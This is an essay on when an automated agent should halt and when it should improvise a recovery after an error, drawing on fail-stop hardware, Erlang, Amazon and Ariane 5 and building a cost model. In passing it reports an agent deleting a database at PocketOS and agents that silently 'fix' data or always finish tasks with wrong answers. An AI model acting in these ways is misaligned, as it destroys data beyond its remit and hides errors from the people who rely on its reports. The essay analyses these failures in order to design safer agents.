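The theory of stopping safely comes from hardware. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building reliable systems from processors that halt on any internal failure before its effects become visible. A year later, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, defined a fail-stop processor by three properties:

- It halts instead of making a wrong change that other processors could see.
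- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives the failure, and the other processors can read it.

Another processor can then take over the work from the last good state. The old import script came close to this ideal. An agent that books an invoice under the wrong month falls short of it in two ways, because other programs read the wrong date and the scheduler receives a success message.

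Real processors don't behave this way, but Schneider showed how to approximate the behavior. To survive one failure, his design runs the same program on two processors and keeps copies of its stored data on three others. Before saving a value, the storage processors compare the requests from the two copies of the program. If the requests differ, the storage processors reject both and signal the two copies to halt. Surviving *k* failures takes *k* + 1 processors for the program and 2*k* + 1 for storage.

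This only works if two healthy processors always make the same request, so it depends on determinism. Two runs of the invoice agent can disagree even when nothing is broken. A company could still run the agent twice on each file and stop whenever the runs disagree. If each run independently picks the wrong month 1 time in 20, the two runs will disagree 9.5% of the time and both be wrong 0.25% of the time. This would cut silent errors from 5% to 0.25%, but the company would also stop on almost a tenth of such files. If the agent misreads a particular file the same way every time, comparing runs won't catch the error.

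### Let it crash

Two processors running the same faulty program will produce the same wrong answer. Replication protects against broken hardware, but Armstrong (2003) told Erlang users in *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* that "replicating faulty software doesn't help". He had helped create Erlang, a programming language for telephone systems. Erlang programmers follow the rule "let it crash" to deal with software errors.

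Armstrong (2003) explains the rule with a small program that translates instructions into numeric codes. The specification defines "load" as 1 and "store" as 2, but doesn't cover "jump". If the program receives "jump", the programmer can't know what it should return, so it should crash and record why. Armstrong complains that many programmers treat a gap in the specification as an opportunity for "creative guess-work", and converting an ambiguous date is the same kind of guesswork.

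When an Erlang process crashes, a separate process called a supervisor handles the recovery. The supervisor does not diagnose the crash. It uses the cause only for the log and to check whether the process was allowed to end without a restart, according to *Let some other process fix the error (Long)*, a message to the Erlang mailing list. It then applies a rule that an engineer chose beforehand. Under the rules described in Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, it may restart only the crashed process, all the processes it supervises, or the crashed process and those that started after it. Each restart begins from a defined state.

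An Erlang supervisor also limits the number of restarts, by default to one in five seconds. If the invoice import were an Erlang process, the bad date would crash it, the supervisor would restart it, and the same date would crash it again. The supervisor would then shut down and leave the problem to the supervisor above it. A temporary fault would probably have gone away after the first restart.

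Armstrong also allows a system to attempt a simpler task when it can't do the original one. Simpler software should perform the simpler task, so that the chance of success rises at each step. Improvised recoveries can instead increase the risk, as at PocketOS, where a routine job ended in a deleted database.

### Amazon's case against fallback

Attempting a simpler task is a form of fallback, and some experienced engineers distrust even fallbacks that they have written and reviewed. In an article for AWS, Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses them. He starts with a program that asks for memory through the standard function *malloc*. If the request fails, most programs simply crash. An engineer could add a second function, *malloc2*, that gets the memory some other way, perhaps from a slower disk. Gabrielson sees several problems with this:

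- She can make *malloc* fail in a test, but a real failure would probably mean that the whole machine was short of memory, which is hard to reproduce at the right moment.
- *malloc2* can fail too.
- It can make things worse, because a slow program now competes for the disk on a machine that is already struggling.
- It must have some drawback, or the program would use it all the time, and that drawback appears just when something else has gone wrong.
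- It may not run for years. Any bug in it stays hidden until then, and its authors will have forgotten how it works.

Around 2001, a fallback caused an outage at Amazon. The website had begun to show shipping speeds, which came from a supply chain database. The database couldn't handle so many queries, so each web server kept a cache of recent answers. If the cache failed, the server fell back to querying the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time. Every server then queried the database, which locked up. This took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds.

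Gabrielson prefers to make the main path more reliable or to return the error to the caller, which can try again. If a service needs a second path, he recommends using both all the time, for example by choosing between their answers at random. Engineers will then notice quickly when either breaks.

#### When nobody wrote the fallback

Improvised recovery is even harder to test. An engineer can read *malloc2* and try to trigger it, but she can't review a recovery that doesn't exist yet, so she has to inject faults into many runs and count the outcomes. The recovery can also fail. In the fault tests by Kaynar and colleagues, about one run in six ended in a wrong answer presented as right.

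The objection about forgotten code is weaker for agents. An agent has no emergency branch that lies unused for years, since the same model handles both errors and routine work. A permission can still lie unused, though, like the PocketOS token's power to delete storage. An agent can also look at the situation before it acts. It might check the database's load before switching to it, which Amazon's servers did not do. But if a thousand agents checked at the same moment, they could all find the database idle and start querying it.

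Gabrielson's advice to spend the engineering effort on the main path is also less compelling when the agent improvises a recovery, because nobody has to write it. But if the agent quietly converts the dates every night, nobody has a reason to update the parser or call the supplier.

### Programs that ignored their own errors

*Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known experiment in favour of continuing after an error. A C program that writes past the end of its allotted memory can corrupt other data or let an attacker take control, so the usual safe remedy is to end the program at the first such error. The compiler used in the experiment instead made the program discard the invalid write and continue. If the program read from an invalid location, it received an invented value.

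The invented values came from a sequence of small whole numbers in which 0 and 1 came up most often. The sequence had to vary because some loops stop only when they read a particular value. A loop in one program searched for a slash character and would have run forever without finding one.

The team tested five widely used programs with known memory errors.

| Program | What triggered the error | Version that stopped | Version that continued |
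| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pine, a mail reader | A sender field with many characters that need quoting | Exited while loading the mailbox | Shortened the field in the message list, but showed it in full in the open message |
| Apache, a web server | An address from which a redirect rule extracted more than ten pieces | Lost one process and started another | Dropped the extra pieces, which it never needed |
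| Sendmail, a mail server | An address crafted by an attacker | Exited at startup because of a more common memory error | Rejected the address as too long |
| Midnight Commander, a file manager | An archive with many links | Exited | Displayed the links as broken |
| Mutt, a mail reader | An unusual folder name | Exited before the user could do anything | Shortened the name, and the mail server replied that no such folder existed |

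When Pine stopped at an error, one unusual message could keep a user from all her mail, and restarting didn't help because the message was still there. Apache survived when its processes stopped because it restarted them, but under a simulated attack the version that continued past errors handled 5.7 times as many legitimate requests. The team also ran its own website on that version for nine months and noticed no problems.

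Rinard and colleagues attribute these results to short error propagation distances, meaning that an error in one request hardly affects later ones. Discarding the invalid writes protected the rest of the memory. The damaged data then either was irrelevant, as with Apache, or failed an existing check, as with Sendmail. They expect the method to work less well for numerical programs, where one wrong value can affect most of the result, and in situations where a program can easily stop and wait for help.

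The invoice job has both features. A wrong date spreads into payments and monthly reports, and someone can look at the file in the morning.

Rinard's later paper, *Survival Techniques for Computer Programs*, has a milder example of the same danger. One technique gives a leaking part of a program a fixed amount of memory to reuse in rotation. This made the web cache Squid more available but also caused some silent failures. When the researchers deliberately made one of these memory areas too small, Squid kept serving pages but sometimes gave wrong answers to network monitoring queries.

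These programs continued by a fixed rule, so the experiments are evidence for continuing but not for improvising. The same is true of a study Gray cites of IBM's MVS operating system. About 90% of the faults in its system software had recovery routines that engineers had written in advance, and these kept the system running in 76% of those cases. The study measured whether the system kept running, not whether its output was correct.

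### When there is no safe way to stop

Gray distinguishes reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing in time. A halted invoice import is reliable but unavailable, which the company can tolerate until morning, whereas a rocket's guidance system can't wait.

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. It had two identical units for measuring its position and movement, one active and one on standby. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that tried to convert a number into an integer format too small to hold it. The specification required a unit to report any exception, save the details and shut down its processor. Both units ran the same software, so both shut down at almost the same time, even though their hardware was working.

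The design followed fail-stop theory but assumed that failures would be random hardware faults, which rarely hit two units at once. The board concluded that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. This would probably have worked, since the failed calculation belonged to a function that Ariane 5 didn't need after lift-off. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending "best-effort data", and ESA (1996) announced that the processor would no longer shut down when it detected a fault.

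Aircraft designers had long treated stopping a part and stopping the whole as separate decisions. *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, from the late 1970s, describes a computer whose units count as either failed or working, with no assumptions about how they fail. The computer can keep working after losing a unit, but the aircraft needs control until it lands. Fail-stop parts make it easier to maintain that control, provided they don't all stop for the same reason.

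### People who improvise

Another argument for recovery comes from studies of hospitals, power plants and air traffic control. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that such systems always contain faults and keep running largely because people work around them. A nurse or plant operator usually picks a well-practised response, but sometimes has to invent one. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed similar ideas into a field called resilience engineering, which studies how people keep work going under conditions nobody planned for. Kitchen Soap's *How Complex Systems Fail* finds that Cook's account also fits large websites.

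Cook calls every action by such a person a gamble. After an accident, the gamble looks foolish, but nobody examines the many similar gambles that succeeded. The collections of agent incidents have the same bias, so a company that judged agents only by their worst recoveries would make the mistake Cook warns about.

This doesn't mean an agent can take over the nurse's role. Cook thinks good improvisation requires close experience of failure, including a sense of how near the system is to its limits. An agent may know a lot about databases in general but nothing about what happened the last time somebody restarted this one. People also differ in training and habits, while a thousand copies of an agent share one model. Cook warns that new technology often removes small, frequent failures and introduces rare, large ones. An agent that handles nearly every bad file but occasionally corrupts the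 accounts would be an example.

### Comparing the costs

The choice depends on what each outcome costs. The following figures are invented. Suppose that stopping costs 1,000, mostly for an engineer's time and the delay. If the agent tries to recover, it succeeds 97% of the time at no cost. It fails visibly 2% of the time at a cost of 1,500, because someone has to clean up after it as well. The remaining 1% of attempts fail silently and cost L. Recovery then has the lower expected cost if

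0.97 × 0 + 0.02 × 1,500 + 0.01 × L < 1,000

which simplifies to 30 + 0.01L < 1,000, or L < 97,000.

More generally, let S be the cost of stopping, V the cost of a visible failure, L the cost of a silent failure, and *v* and *u* the probabilities of visible and silent failure. Recovery costs less than stopping on average if L < (S − *v*V)/*u*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Recovery is cheaper if L is below |
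| --- | --- |
| None | 97,000 |
| 5% of recoveries fail silently, and 93% succeed | 19,400 |
| Visible failures cost 50,000, because the agent's changes are irreversible | 0, so stopping always wins |
| A check catches nine in ten silent failures in time, at 1,500 each | 956,500 |
| The fault returns for five nights, but one stop would get it repaired | 17,000 |
| Stopping costs 5,000 | 497,000 |

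Irreversible actions can remove the advantage of recovering even if the agent never fails silently. In the third row, visible failures alone cost 1,000 on average, as much as stopping. This is a good reason to let an agent improvise while it reads data but stop it before it deletes any.

Silent failures also get more expensive the longer they last. Suppose a wrong entry costs another 2,000 for each night it goes unnoticed. Recovery is then cheaper than stopping only if someone finds the entry within 48 nights. Errors can stay hidden for weeks, as in the earlier example, where the accounts department didn't find its March invoice until May.

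The recurring-fault row matters for the invoice job because a supplier that changes its date format will send the new format every night. Stopping once costs 1,000 and gets the parser repaired. Recovery costs at least 30 a night even without silent failures, so after 34 nights it has cost more than the stop. An agent that recovers and also reports the fault clearly would avoid most of this repeated cost.

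#### Unknown failure rates

A real company doesn't know *u*. If L is 50,000, recovery is cheaper as long as fewer than 1.94% of attempts fail silently. Showing this with 95% confidence, by the method used earlier for clean runs, takes 153 recoveries with no silent failure. If L is a million, the limit is 0.097% and the test takes 3,087 recoveries. Someone has to compare the result of each recovery with a known right answer. These numbers are optimistic because they depend on the other rates and costs being correct.

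Average cost can also be the wrong basis for the decision. If L is 90,000, recovery costs 930 on average, slightly less than the 1,000 cost of stopping. A small company with 50,000 in the bank might still prefer to stop, because a certain loss of 1,000 is better for it than a 1% chance of bankruptcy.

### The same mistake in many places

Suppose that 1,000 companies use the same agent and that all their suppliers switch to the same new date format on one night. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing silently, about ten companies get wrong dates. If the shared model always gives the same result at every company, there is a 99% chance that no company gets wrong dates and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

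The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, so correlation changes the expected cost only if the cost of each failure depends on how many others occur. Correlation usually raises the cost, because large joint failures tend to cost more than the sum of small ones. Ten companies can correct their payments with a few phone calls, but a thousand might overwhelm the banks and accountants whose help they need. Suppose a silent failure costs a company 20,000 when it happens alone and 200,000 when it happens to every company at once. The expected cost of recovery then rises from 230 per company to 2,030, and stopping becomes the better choice.

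Determinism can make an agent's mistake worse, because every copy that receives the same input will repeat it. Random sampling leads copies to different choices when several outputs are about equally likely, but it won't help if the model assigns a high probability to a wrong output.

Components can also stop together for the same reason, as they did on Ariane 5. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, distributed an oversized configuration file across its network. The programs that forward web traffic refreshed their files every five minutes, and those that tried to load the oversized file crashed, according to ThousandEyes. Refusing a bad file might have been sensible for a single machine, but across the whole network it caused about two hours and ten minutes of serious failures, according to Cloudflare (2025).

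### What favours each choice

| Stop if | Recover if |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting is cheap and someone can help soon | Stopping causes harm within minutes |
| The agent lacks information that only a person has | The agent can find and check the right answer |
| The next action is irreversible | The agent can undo everything it does |
| A mistake would stay hidden and spread | A check would find a mistake quickly |
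| The fault will return until someone repairs it | The fault is temporary |
| Many systems would make the same mistake at once | The recovery affects one small part first |

If a stop, a visible failure and a silent failure are equally disastrous, as when each would destroy the rocket, then S = V = L. Under the formula, recovery is then better whenever it has any chance of success. Ariane's engineers therefore had little to lose from a doubtful estimate of the rocket's position.

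In a talk, Armstrong (2017) sorted systems by the consequences of failure, from satellites and air traffic control down to video streaming, and noted that engineers build and validate each kind differently. Errors within the same job can also call for different responses.

If the connection drops during the invoice job, the agent should retry, because the fault is temporary and reading a file twice does no harm. If a date is ambiguous, the agent should set that file aside and import the others, because the delay does little harm, a wrong month may stay hidden for weeks, and the supplier can settle the question in a short email. If the same file also contains 25/03/2026, the day evidently comes first, and the agent can reasonably convert the dates and report the change.

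In a cloud outage, the service has already stopped, and every minute is expensive. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers ended the November outage by stopping the spread of a bad file, inserting an older one they knew worked, and restarting the affected software. They had first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. An agent with the same wrong diagnosis and broad permissions might have started blocking legitimate visitors.

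Cloudflare later called its old behaviour "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic". Its systems now use the last configuration that worked, if they can. If they can't, each product either continues with reduced functions or refuses traffic, depending on what Cloudflare has chosen for it. For example, a filter that scores how likely visitors are to be bots can let everyone through for an hour, but a login check shouldn't. These fixed fallbacks handle known kinds of failure. An agent would be more useful for other failures, if it tried each repair on a few machines first and could reverse it.

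When a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein gets an implausible reading from its flow sensor, the safest response depends on the drug. If it is a strong painkiller, an overdose can kill, while a short interruption is usually tolerable, so the pump should stop and sound an alarm. If the drug is keeping up the patient's blood pressure, stopping may be more dangerous, and it might be better to continue at the last verified rate until a nurse arrives. Doctors and engineers can make both decisions in advance, and the pump then needs only a setting for which drug it contains. An agent that invented a new dose would add a risk of silent failure where such a failure does the most harm. The agent could more safely help the nurse find the cause of the reading.

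### Would a more capable model change the answer?

A better model will presumably recover more often, but its success rate isn't enough to decide whether the company should let it. Starting from the invented example, compare three possible replacements:

| Model | Succeeds | Fails visibly | Fails silently | Recovery is cheaper if L is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97% | 2% | 1% | 97,000 |
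| A | 99% | 0% | 1% | 100,000 |
| B | 97.9% | 2% | 0.1% | 970,000 |
| C | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% | about 66,700 |

Model A succeeds most often but barely changes the threshold. Model B raises the threshold tenfold because it fails silently less often. Model C succeeds more often than the original, but the case for recovery is weaker with it because it always finishes the task and some of its extra answers are wrong. Training a model to complete more tasks could produce any of these results.

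A more capable model can also find more ways around an obstacle, so it may do more damage when it chooses badly, which raises L. But it can also reduce the cost of stopping. If the import halts at 2 a.m. and the model has a tested new parser ready for approval by breakfast, the stop might cost 200 instead of 1,000. With the original failure rates, the threshold then falls to 17,000, so better models could be a reason to stop more often.

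A company should ask for evidence about the errors its own agent will meet. For the invoice job, it could build pairs of test files in which the date format can be determined from another date or the supplier's records in one file but not in the other. A suitable agent would convert the first file and stop on the second. An agent that converts both would be right by luck on about half of the second kind, and those lucky guesses would raise its ordinary success rate.

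The company would also need the agent to report every recovery, so that people can repair recurring faults, and would need to repeat the tests with each new model version. If the agent runs in many places, the tests should include faults that affect every copy at once. Testing each of Amazon's caches separately wouldn't have exposed the danger, because the database could easily cope with the failure of a single cache.
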